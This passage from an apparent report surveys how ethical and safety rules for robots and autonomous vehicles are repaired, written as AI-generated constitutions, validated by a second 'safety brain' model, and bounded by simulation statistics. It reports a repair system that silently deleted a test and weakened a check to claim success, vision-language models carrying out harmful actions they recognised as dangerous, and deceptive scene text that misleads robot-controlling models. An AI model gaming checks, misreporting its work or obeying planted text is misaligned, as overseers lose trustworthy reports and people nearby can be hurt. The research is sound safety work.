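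No distance satisfies all three constraints, so the rule needs another condition, such as whether staff use the exit to evacuate beds. The loop revealed this need after three failures, but it could not have produced the condition by itself if the simulator recorded nothing about beds.

*AutoSpec* (2026) applies the method to safety rules for AI agents and, like GenEth, uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. It replays recorded runs already labeled safe or unsafe. If the rules miss an unsafe run, some rule is too narrow and the software broadens it. If they flag a safe run, a rule is too broad and the software tightens it. Matching the repair to the mistake helps keep the rulebook from growing endlessly. However, the repairs depend on the labels, and people disagree about how to label runs for ethical rules.

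A simulator is also a weaker checker than a theorem prover. When a theorem prover finds no counterexample, there may be none, but a simulator has only tried some cases. A counterexample can also disappear because someone added an assumption that excludes the situation, so *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), which is about verifying ordinary software, warns that its disappearance "carries no information on its own". For example, an engineer could remove the fire-exit failure by assuming that visitors never fill the corridor.

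### FixDrive

FixDrive, from the group behind LawBreaker and REDriver, is the most complete published version of the loop for driving. Sun and colleagues wanted repairs that people could read and that would apply to more than one incident, so they had a language model write them as short rules.

The rules are written in µDrive, a language that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) designed so that passengers could tell a car how to drive. Each rule has a trigger and one or more actions, and may also have conditions and an event that ends it. For example, one rule is triggered when the car enters a junction. If the light is green and there is an obstacle within 20 metres, the rule sets the cruising speed to 30 km/h until the car leaves the junction.

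FixDrive works through a failed run as follows:

1. It turns the record of the run into a trace and calculates the robustness score at each step.
2. It finds the violation moment, when the score first reaches zero, and the near-miss moment, when the score first falls to a chosen threshold. With a speed limit of 60 km/h and a threshold of 5, the near miss is at 55 km/h and the violation at 60.
3. It takes a picture of the driving display at each of the two moments.
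4. It sends both pictures to GPT-4 Turbo with the text of the law, the weather, the time between the pictures and the car's current settings. The prompt asks the model to suppose that it is a driver.
5. It makes the model answer in a fixed format, so that the result is always a valid µDrive program.
6. It installs the program in Apollo and reruns the scenario.

Sun and colleagues tried this on eight scenarios in which Apollo regularly failed, attempting 20 repairs for each. In the table, the figures for Apollo and REDriver are the share of runs without a violation. The FixDrive column gives the share of repair attempts that worked.

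| Failure | Apollo alone | With REDriver | FixDrive attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to yield to traffic going straight on, and crashes | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Turns left at a stop sign into oncoming traffic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Enters a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Enters a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Gets stuck behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
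| Drives too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mishandles a congested junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Once FixDrive had found a working repair, Apollo complied in every rerun, including in four scenarios where REDriver never helped. In the first of these, REDriver relied on Apollo's incorrect prediction that the other vehicle would not get in the way. The FixDrive repair made Apollo keep larger distances from vehicles in general, so the error mattered less. Sun and colleagues counted a repair as working only if it led to no violations, which partly explains the perfect compliance.

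Success depended heavily on the pictures. When the team described the two moments in words instead, the success rate was 20% or lower in every scenario except the one about fog and rain.

Each repair attempt took under 15 minutes of computing and about $0.08 in language model fees. At a success rate of 15%, a team needs six or seven attempts on average, which costs roughly $0.50, far less than paying an engineer for an afternoon. The team also needs time to rerun the scenario after each attempt.

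The choice of near-miss threshold is more worrying. Sun and colleagues tried seven values from 1 to 30, and only 15 led to a working repair in all eight scenarios within ten attempts. For the car that failed to yield, a low threshold gave a picture of the car already in the other vehicle's way, and a high one gave a picture from before the car had begun to turn. Some of the failures at other thresholds could be bad luck, because a method that works on 15% of attempts has about a one in five chance of failing ten times in a row. But the team picked 15 using the same eight scenarios on which it reported its results, so it is unknown whether that threshold would work in other scenarios.

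FixDrive's repairs change the planner's settings, such as how far to stay behind other vehicles, but they don't check the trajectories the planner then produces. FixDrive is therefore not a validator in the sense of a final check, and an unlawful trajectory can still reach the controls. A careful developer would probably also want an enforcer such as REDriver.

A valid program may still not be sensible. µDrive includes an action that lets the car ignore traffic signs, which Wang and colleagues admit is dangerous in general, and the fixed format does not rule it out. The published repair for the failure to yield contains a second rule, about where to stop at red lights, although the light was green. The whole repair is only about twenty short, readable lines, so a person approving it can ask why that rule is there, and should, even though the rule looks harmless.

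Repairs may also interfere with one another as more are added. If an active µDrive rule sets the following distance to 10 metres and a new one would set it to 15, the car ignores the new rule until the old one ends. If both become active at once, the language does not specify which one applies.

### Repairs that fit only the failure

A repair that makes the failed scenario pass may not prevent other failures of the same kind. Programmers call this overfitting, and Shaw and colleagues warn about it in automated repair generally.

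Sun and colleagues checked for side effects by running their 22 different repairs on 269 other scenarios that come with Apollo. The car finished 253 of them, including all 244 it had finished before, and had 8 accidents instead of 9. It also drove faster on average, and on one of the three maps it used a third more energy by the team's rough estimate.

The comparison on the official scenarios is good evidence that the repairs do little damage elsewhere, but it doesn't really test whether they generalise. Those scenarios cover ordinary city driving, most of which Apollo already handled, and the comparison did not count breaches of traffic law. To test generalisation, the team would have needed new scenarios in which a car is about to make the same mistake, such as failing to yield to a lorry instead of a car at a different junction.

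Passing the scenario that previously failed is weaker evidence that a rule change works than it seems. *ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of correcting two driving systems in simulation. For each system, it used 200 runs that had ended in a collision and 200 that had gone well. One baseline changed the car's decisions at random.

| Method | Collisions prevented (Roach / Pylot) | Good runs spoiled (Roach / Pylot) |
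|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 27% / 16.5% | 6.5% / 2.5% |
| Fixed rule on time to collision | 58% / 42% | 3% / 1.5% |
| ADReFT, a trained model | 90.5% / 78.5% | 5.5% / 2.5% |

Random interference prevented between a sixth and a quarter of the collisions. Many crashes depend on exact timing, and almost any disturbance can avert them. A repair could therefore pass when the simulation is rerun, even if it doesn't address the cause of the crash.

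A single threshold can transfer poorly between driving scenarios. On Pylot, the fixed rule prevented 75% of collisions when merging from a slip road but only 5% when turning left.

The last column deserves attention because the test used equal numbers of bad and good runs, while in real driving good runs are far more common. Suppose 10 drives in 1,000 would end in a collision. At the rates for Roach, ADReFT would prevent 9 of those collisions and cause a violation in 54 of the 990 drives that would have gone well. The real number of violations would probably be lower, because ordinary drives are easier than the ones in the test, but a repair that does very well on a balanced test can still do more harm than good.

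Newer studies of AI agents that repair their own software have had mixed results. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents repaired programs after something in the programs' environment had changed. The repairs dealt with that change, but the programs handled other changes no better than before. They were correct on 48% of days, compared with 47% before the repairs. Some repairs also broke what used to work. Performance in the original environment fell to less than half its original level after 1 of 58 repair sessions with one coding agent, and after more than a fifth of sessions with three other models. This is a strong reason to rerun the earlier scenarios every time.

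*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) is more encouraging. Skills that needed no repair passed 96.4% of the cases the agent had seen and 91.0% of hidden ones. After three rounds of repair, the figures were 92.8% and 85.4%, so the gap grew by just two points. Only about seven of the 300 episodes (2.2%) went to a third round, and those were presumably the hardest tasks. Neither study involved robots or ethical rules.

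### Held-out scenarios

The usual remedy is to divide the scenarios in two before anyone writes a repair. The person or program making the repair works with only one part, and a different person uses the other to decide whether to accept the repair. Rerunning earlier scenarios is not a substitute, because whoever writes the rule knows them and can fit the rule to each one.

The held-out part needs two kinds of scenario. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), which describes automated repair for recommendation software, calls them target and control cases. Target cases are variations on the failure, which the repair should fix. Control cases are situations the system already handled correctly, which the repair should not affect. If a repair to an ethical rule caused new needless vetoes, they would show up in the control cases.

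AgentX also keeps the choice of test cases and the rules for acceptance out of the repairing program's control, so that the program can't pass by removing or weakening tests. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a system of language models for repairing software tests that did both. It reported success on one group after silently deleting one of the group's two tests, and it weakened a check in another group. AgentX's precaution also makes sense for FixDrive, or for a model that amends a robot's constitution.

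Good target cases are hard to produce. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate variations on known driving failures, changing the weather, the route or the other vehicles while trying to preserve the cause. Two doctoral students reviewed 180 of these variations. Although 94 of the 180 triggered some kind of violation, only 65 clearly failed for the same reason as the original, while 34 were borderline and 81 did not preserve the cause. When the models were given only the type of failure and not its cause, a variation on a collision could turn into a car running a red light. A team that used that variation as a target case would be testing its repair against a different problem.

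Held-out scenarios also need replacing once the team has used them to revise a rule. Suppose the hospital team tests its second fire-exit repair on 50 new floor plans, again with invented numbers, and the robot blocks an exit in four of them. In three of those, the exit is at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the robot moves away from the exit but stops in the doorway that leads to it. The team can now write a better rule that covers the whole escape route, not just the exit door. Because the team used these floor plans to write that rule, they become ordinary tests, and the next version needs new held-out plans.

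## Robot rules in ordinary language, judged by an AI model, from 2024

Translating traffic law or care rules into conditions that software can test often changes what the rules require. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on text and images, can use a rule written in ordinary English. Given a camera picture, a proposed action and a rule such as "Do not hand a hot drink to a child", it outputs whether the action would break the rule, so developers don't have to define a hot drink or write a detector for one.

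Researchers call a list of such rules a robot constitution. Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024), a system for collecting training data with many robots at once, used an early one. A large model proposed tasks based on what the robots' cameras showed, and the constitution in its prompt guided both the proposals and a round of criticism. People wrote that constitution by hand, with rules about safety and what the robot's body could do. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, object in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that a hand-written list covers too few of the unusual dangers a robot may meet. They had AI models generate the rules instead.

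### From an edited photograph to a rule

The method starts from ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing head cameras.

1. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, suggests a change that would make the scene hazardous, such as adding a chainsaw to a dining table.
2. An image generator edits the picture accordingly.
3. Gemini invents several contexts for the new picture. For each context, it writes instructions that are desirable, neutral or undesirable.
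4. In the same step, it writes rules that would prevent the undesirable instructions.

The contexts can reverse the verdict. A robot butler clearing the table should put the chainsaw away in a drawer, but a construction robot ordered to demolish a wooden structure may pick it up and cut off a table leg. One rule from this picture, "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being", suits both robots.

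This produces thousands of rules, too many for a person to review. Sermanet and colleagues tried picking some at random, and separately tried having a model summarise them by theme, which turned 765 rules into a 306-line document. Auto-merging worked better. It goes through the rules one at a time and adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution does not already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict.

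Auto-merging still leaves much repetition. One merged constitution of about 64 rules has instructions in five places for the robot to ask for help or clarification when it is unsure. A shorter one mixes general and specific rules, listing a duty to act safely alongside a ban on putting non-compostable items in the compost bin.

The software puts the full constitution in the prompt with the picture, the context and the instruction, and has the model judge whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model classifies this as a violation, cites the rule about fire and electrical hazards, and suggests turning off the stove first.

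### Amending a rule with invented cases

Rules written this way have gaps, so Sermanet and colleagues added a process they call auto-amending. A language model invents a situation that breaks a rule, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more.

The main example is Asimov's first law. If a patient will die without surgery that the robot can perform, the law forbids both operating, because cutting the patient open is an injury, and letting the patient die, because that is harm through inaction. The amendment replaces the absolute ban with a duty to minimise harm, so the robot may operate.

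A further round, invented here, shows why one amendment is rarely enough. The same patient is awake and refuses the operation. The rule "minimise harm" could still allow the robot to operate, so it needs a clause about consent. The next patient is unconscious and cannot consent, so the rule needs another clause. Sermanet and colleagues found that after ten rounds the rules had become general and wordy. One constitution began as a one-sentence instruction to the robot to do what it thought it should do. After ten amendments, it was more than eight times as long and included advice on conflicting duties, long-term consequences and non-human life.

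The process resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, except that one language model is both learner and checker, and the loop ends when that model generates no new suggestions. The published steps also don't include rerunning earlier cases to check whether an amendment made the rule fail on any it used to get right.

### Agreement with people

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV Benchmark, which is unrelated to DARPA's ASIMOV programme. The full collection contains about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all without human labels. The part used for evaluation has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. Of these labels, 789 concern the edited pictures, 163 concern accidents based on US hospital records, and 188 concern dilemmas, many from science fiction.

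The score, called alignment, is the percentage of instructions on which the model's verdict matches the human verdict. It was measured in two modes. In normal mode, the model answers the question. In adversary mode, the model is prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution if it has one. This mode imitates a judge with bad values and shows how much guidance the written rules provide. The scores below are all for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

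| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Nine principles adapted from the AI company Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
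| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is almost 26 points above the score without a constitution, but most of that difference comes from adversary mode. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison in that mode is uneven. Without a constitution, the model must judge whether an instruction is undesirable while being told to reverse its definition of the term, and it has no written rules to use instead.

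In normal mode, the best constitution adds only about four points. A once-amended, two-line constitution that tells the robot to do what a good person would do scores slightly higher, at 88.8%. The 32 generated rules made the model's ordinary judgement worse than having no rules until Sermanet and colleagues amended them. Amending doesn't always help, since it lowered the score of Asimov's laws in both modes.

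The winning constitution is about as long as a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it, but few hospital ethics committees would finish reading one this long. The researchers point to a much shorter alternative, a set of 32 rules generated from science fiction and amended twice. It has about 12,500 characters and averages 82.3%.

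Some of the differences in score are probably luck. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on the same evaluation set, so the top score is likely to be slightly too high, and with 1,140 labels a gap of one or two points means little. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the rules and judged the answers. It also wrote many of the test instructions and their first labels, which people then checked and sometimes corrected. If the checkers tended to accept its labels when in doubt, the scores would overstate how well it agrees with people.

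The hospital accidents give better evidence that the generated rules work on new cases, because the rules came from the edited pictures rather than the accidents. Six generated rules raised Gemini's score on the accidents from 89.7% to 94.7%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 93.2%, even though GPT-4 Turbo wasn't used to write them. But with only 163 human labels, a five-point gain is about eight answers.

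A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors are needless vetoes and how many are missed violations. In a live video test, the model correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion, it vetoed cutting the banana because the constitution protected fragile items. It also vetoed cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana veto as a failure of common sense but regard the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

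Some generated rules would cause frequent, needless vetoes, such as "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision." A person can delete that rule in a few seconds, which is easier than retraining a network. Sermanet and colleagues would keep it for some healthcare settings, where a robot may need a supervisor at all times.

The benchmark uses edited pictures and written descriptions of scenes, with no physical simulation. The scores therefore measure how often a model's opinion of an instruction matches a person's, not what a robot would do or whether anyone would get hurt. Many of the questions can be answered without the picture, because an instruction such as swinging a chainsaw around is unsafe in almost any scene. To test whether a model uses the picture, the team wrote 159 more instructions by hand, such as "Place finger under this", where only the picture shows whether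 there is a blade overhead.

### The safety brain

Sermanet and colleagues also propose a way to use the constitution in a working robot. A "main brain" talks to the user and plans. Before any instruction reaches the robot's body or any reply reaches the user, a separate "safety brain" acts as a validator by checking whether it violates the constitution. The safety brain sits in a protected module that users cannot reach, and it needs camera images that nobody has tampered with.

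They did not build the safety brain, but they tested its central idea, a second model checking the first, on seven driving scenes in which the main model had already issued a dangerous command. Without a constitution, the second model caught five of the seven commands. It caught all seven when the prompt also told it to work through examples before answering and to treat the scene as real. It also caught all seven with some constitutions, but only five with others, including Asimov's laws. Because all seven commands were dangerous, a checker that refused everything would also have scored 100%, so the test does not measure how often the safety brain would stop a car unnecessarily.

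*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that deceptive text in an instruction or in the scene can mislead AI models that control robots. A judge built on a similar model may have the same weakness.

### Videos, payloads and people nearby

The successor benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models can follow a developing accident and stay within a robot's physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 pictures paired with a physical constraint. Five people labelled each scenario and video, and the team discarded cases on which they disagreed too much. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the disputed cases that make ethical rules hard to write.

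The leading models of September 2025 did best on text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at naming the injury that someone risked in a written scene. They were worse at predicting how a particular action would change the danger, which is closer to a validator's job. The best score on that task was 74%. On video, accuracy at recognising the risk fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

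The pictures with constraints were hardest. In one, the robot can carry 10 kilograms per arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and cannot lift anything heavier. The model has to point to the objects the robot may pick up. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers included a forbidden object. Jindal and colleagues then trained one of Google's robotics models on 200 more examples to list every object, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and only then answer. After this training, it had the lowest violation rate in the comparison, and its written reasoning was about half as long.

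In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves other software to control its movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people, and that it stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near. It can also find the moment of a key event in a video, such as the point to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot moving at 0.6 metres a second would travel another 58 centimetres if it stopped for a pedestrian that late.

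Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stopping feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and does not present it as a substitute for conventional protection. The page also compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover.

The release came with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Such tests are part of a wider move away from scoring written answers. *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that these answers reveal little about the consequences of physical actions.

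### Knowing the danger and causing it anyway

The best evidence on that difference is in *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026). The team put twelve vision-language models in control of a robot arm in a physics simulator. They built 91 household scenes in which carrying out the instruction causes harm. For instance, "Close the microwave" is harmless unless a cat is in the way of the door. None of the tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse. In a separate test, the team showed each model the same scene and instruction and asked whether carrying it out would be risky.

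| Model | Calls the instruction risky when asked | Refuses because of the danger when in control | Causes the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

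In the remaining runs, the robot failed at the task for other reasons. Three other models caused little harm, mostly because they could rarely carry out the instruction.

In about half of the harmful runs, the model's notes never mentioned the person, animal or object in danger, or never treated the hazard as dangerous. In another 16%, the model noted a danger and went ahead with a precaution that did not work. Claude Fable 5.2, which refused more often than most, accounted for many of these runs. In one, it took care not to collide with a baby but put medicine beside the baby, creating a poisoning risk. Poisoning scenes had the highest rate of harm across all twelve models, at 61.1% of runs.

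The prompt in the main test did not mention safety. When Chang and colleagues added a sentence reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings, refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6% and harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. This closed only a small part of the gap between what the models recognised and what they did.

The results are a good argument for a separate validator. GPT-6 Luna refused about one in eight dangerous instructions while controlling the arm, but flagged 19 out of 20 when its only task was to judge whether they were dangerous. A second copy of the same model, used to screen instructions, might have prevented most of the harm. Chang and colleagues tested this judgment only on hazardous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would get a perfect score, and the benchmark does not show how many safe instructions the second copy would block.

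A gate matters even more for vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and instructions directly into arm movements. They learn by copying demonstrations, which include no examples of refusing. Chang and colleagues tested eight of these models, and almost none ever held still when faced with danger. After further training on harmless demonstrations, one model became better at its tasks, but its rate of harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A constitution in the prompt would probably have little effect on a model that has only learned to move, so something else has to apply the rules before the instruction reaches the model.

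### Speed, repeatability, auditing and breadth

Formal rules are much faster to check than rules in ordinary language. Checking them takes under 2 milliseconds in De Sanctis and colleagues' care robot, whereas a language model first has to process the constitution, the picture and the instruction. Sermanet and colleagues warn that their longest constitution could be too slow to use. Language models are therefore better suited to checking goals and tasks than trajectories. Smaller models are faster but often less accurate. For example, Jindal and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini was about 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at recognising the type of injury.

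A formula also always gives the same answer for the same inputs, whereas a language model's answer can change with the wording. Chang and colleagues reworded instructions to refer to an object by its colour or position instead of its name. The three strongest models still refused at least 92% of the scenes they had refused before, but GPT-6 Luna refused only 36% of the scenes it had refused before, and Kimi K3 only 17%. A language model also has no fixed reading of "unless", whereas each SLEEC rule language at least defines one.

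English rules and logical formulas are more evenly matched when it comes to auditing. Anyone can read an English constitution, while few nurses can read temporal logic. The judge also gives a reason and cites a rule, but these are part of the model's output and do not prove how it reached the verdict. When one constitution's judge rejected a driving command, it cited ten of the 24 rules, which would not help an engineer decide which one to change. With a formula, the engineer can calculate which condition failed and by how much.

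English rules clearly cover a wider range of hazards than formal ones. Sermanet and colleagues want a robot to avoid serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, putting a soft toy on a hot stove, or tipping a full wine glass. Writing a detector and a formula for each of these would take a long time, and the list has no end. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which scores recorded robot runs with signal temporal logic, is much narrower. It uses eight families of rules in scenes without people, and it accepts a threshold only if it comes from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark. Rules about heat or distance from people would need extra sensor signals.

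### Language models that feed formal checks

Hybrid designs use a language model for interpretation and ordinary software for the final check. For example, the model can translate English into rules that a person can approve before the robot starts work, much as FixDrive's model writes its repairs in a fixed format. The slow and unpredictable translation then happens only once, and the robot runs only the approved rules.

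Another approach is to check a model's commands while the robot is working. *Towards Agentic Robots* lists a pouring robot whose software validates the values in each command, then checks whether the planned motion is feasible. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines high-level reasoning about safety with low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, that the model can trigger.

The payload constraint from ASIMOV-2.0 shows how such a division could work. Most of the rule is arithmetic:

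- up to 10 kilograms, lift with one arm
- more than 10 and up to 20 kilograms, lift with both arms
- more than 20 kilograms, do not lift

Ordinary software can apply this rule almost instantly and never gets the comparison wrong. The difficult part is estimating a crate's weight from a picture, which the vision-language model does. Suppose it estimates 18 kilograms and the crate weighs 24. The formal check approves a lift with both arms, and the robot drops the crate. The hybrid has failed, but an engineer can weigh the crate and see at once that the estimate was wrong and the rule was fine. The team could then have the model give a range, such as 15 to 26 kilograms, and apply the rule to the upper end, although this would veto some safe lifts.

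This works less well when there is nothing to weigh. For a rule about entering a patient's room, the language model might have to supply the statement "the patient is comfortable with being seen". The formal part would then only check whether that statement is true or false, leaving almost all of the ethical judgement to the language model.

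## What simulated tests can show about ethical behaviour

Suppose the hospital robot makes 1,000 simulated deliveries and breaks no rule. This result puts an upper limit on its true violation rate, but the rate may still be above zero. A robot that breaks a rule on average once in 2,000 deliveries has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 without a violation.

If the robot breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of deliveries, and the deliveries are independent of one another, its chance of completing 1,000 without a violation is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

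(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a robot completes 1,000 simulated deliveries without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.3%, or three violations per 1,000 deliveries. A robot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 without a violation. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of violation-free runs, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million such runs. A single violation in the 1,000 deliveries raises the bound to about 0.47%.

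Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on how often the situation comes up. The robotaxi company Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week (Education Week, 2026). At 3,000 encounters a week, a rate of 0.3% would mean nine illegal passes a week, and 1,000 simulated encounters without an illegal pass could not rule that out.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and the repeats are nearly identical, it has effectively tested only 20 situations, and the bound is closer to 14% than to 0.3%.

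Simulated runs can put a bound on a robot's failure rate in real use only if they are a random sample of the situations it will meet there. De Sanctis and colleagues' care robot passed 750 generated cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.4% on its failure rate for cases generated in the same way. In a real rehabilitation centre, some of those cases would occur every day and others would never occur.

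### Why a search cannot give a rate

Tools such as LawBreaker steer towards trouble on purpose, so their scenarios are nothing like a random sample. To get from such scenarios to a violation rate, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs:

violation rate = sum over situations of (share of deliveries × chance of a violation there)

The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Share of real deliveries | Chance of a violation | Contribution to the rate |
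|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Crowded corridor | 4.9% | 1% | 0.049% |
| Crowded corridor, with a wheelchair behind the robot | 0.1% | 40% | 0.040% |

The robot breaks a rule in about 0.09% of deliveries, or one in 1,100. A search that finds the wheelchair scenario will keep generating variations of it, and perhaps 40% of its runs will end in a violation. Treating that figure as the robot's ordinary rate would overstate the rate by a factor of about 450. The search might also rarely test the plain crowded corridor, which causes slightly more of the violations in practice.

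If the team knows how often each situation occurs, it can test rare situations heavily and then weight the results by those frequencies. The frequencies have to come from records of real use, which a new robot doesn't have. A search that finds no violations also doesn't put an upper limit on how often they occur.

Search is still the better way to discover what can go wrong. In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose searching for two kinds of situation. In the first, the system plainly breaks a rule, such as by failing to give way to an ambulance. The second is a dilemma, such as when giving way would mean hitting a kerb or another car. Dilemmas test the rules as much as the system, because they show whether people accept the decisions that follow from the rules. The group also proposes rewarding variety in the search results, so that the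 search doesn't keep finding the same failure.

### Sensors, people and values

A perfectly representative set of simulated situations can still differ from the real world in three ways.

Simulated sensors may be more accurate than real ones. Some simulators give the software the true position of every object, and those that generate camera images may leave out glare or a dirty lens. Engineers can measure the difference by comparing recorded data from real sensors with the simulator's version of the same scene.

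It is hard to check whether simulated people behave like real ones. They follow a script or a statistical model, and usually don't change their habits when a robot arrives. Real visitors crowd round it, children step in front of it to make it stop, and nurses learn which doorway it has trouble with. Records from a trial in one hospital help, but people may behave differently in another hospital, or in the same one a year later.

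The remaining gap is between what a rule measures and the value it is meant to protect. The hospital robot's 1-metre rule, for example, is meant to protect people's safety and comfort. A robot that followed a frightened patient down the whole ward at 1.1 metres would break no rule, and even a flawless simulator would record no violations. More realism closes the other gaps but not this one, because the fault is in what the simulator counts. To detect the problem, somebody has to watch the run or ask the patient.

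### DARPA's attempt to measure readiness

In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the US military research agency DARPA seeks ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a given autonomous weapon is to handle it. The approach is modelled on "technology readiness levels", a scale that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a technology is. ASIMOV's version would cover the US Defense Department's five principles for AI, which say it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

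In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts, six with companies and one with the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The programme does not develop weapons or algorithms for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

The call sets targets for the benchmark itself.

| Measure | Meaning | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
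| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can score correctly | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How many of its inputs it can do without | No target | To be decided |

Meeting these targets is only weak evidence that the scores are right. In DARPA's worked example of repeatability, a benchmark assesses 50 similar scenarios, gives 30 of them the same score, and so earns 60%. By that method, a benchmark that gave every weapon the same score would earn 100%. The formal definition instead requires the "correct" level, so people must first agree on what is correct. DARPA planned for a separate group of advisers on ethics, law and society to review the scenarios and results from a human point of view.

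DARPA accepts that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce real sensor data, but says that ASIMOV measures how a weapon reasons about an engagement and that other tests cover how well it recognises objects. A weapon that would misidentify its target in the field could therefore still score well, as it could in the governor's own tests.

### A level for each principle

One of the contractors is the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Two of its researchers worked on a DARPA-funded method with Arkin and Wagner from the ethical governor project. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, outline the following steps:

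1. The testers describe a mission in general terms, including what can vary. Their example is the governor's old test case, the convoy near a hospital and an apartment building.
2. They score the ethical difficulty of the mission and the ethical capability of the weapon. The capability score comes from evidence such as its design and earlier testing. Both scores are static, meaning that the testers fix them before the simulation starts.
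3. Software generates many variants of the mission and runs the weapon through each one.
4. A dynamic score rates what the weapon did in each variant. It draws on data from inside the system, such as what the weapon detected and how it assessed the surroundings, as well as on its final decision.
5. The testers combine the three scores into a readiness level for each of the five principles.

A level consists of a number and sometimes a letter. The number is 0 for an illegal use, 1 for the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher for percentage improvements on that minimum. The letter marks an ethical ability that goes beyond the law. For example, an A means that the weapon deliberately reduces civilian harm further than the law requires. A rating might read "responsible, 2A".

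Each level rests on an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for its purpose. The argument starts from the claim that the weapon acts ethically, which nobody can prove directly, and divides it into smaller claims until simulated observations can support them. A commander who doubts a rating could then trace it back to the evidence. The argument is weak where claims are divided, because the smaller claims may all be true without proving the larger one. Simulated data also cannot reveal a claim that the designers forgot to include.

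The paper is a proposal that does not rate any actual weapon, give a formula for combining the three scores, or specify how to measure a 20% improvement in lawfulness. The programme's two one-year phases should end around the start of 2027, yet DARPA's *ASIMOV* page lists aims but no results. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the New South Wales project, makes a fair case for trying anyway. In ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, he says that international debate about autonomous weapons has stayed general, whereas his team wants to evaluate particular systems.

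### Whose values the score contains

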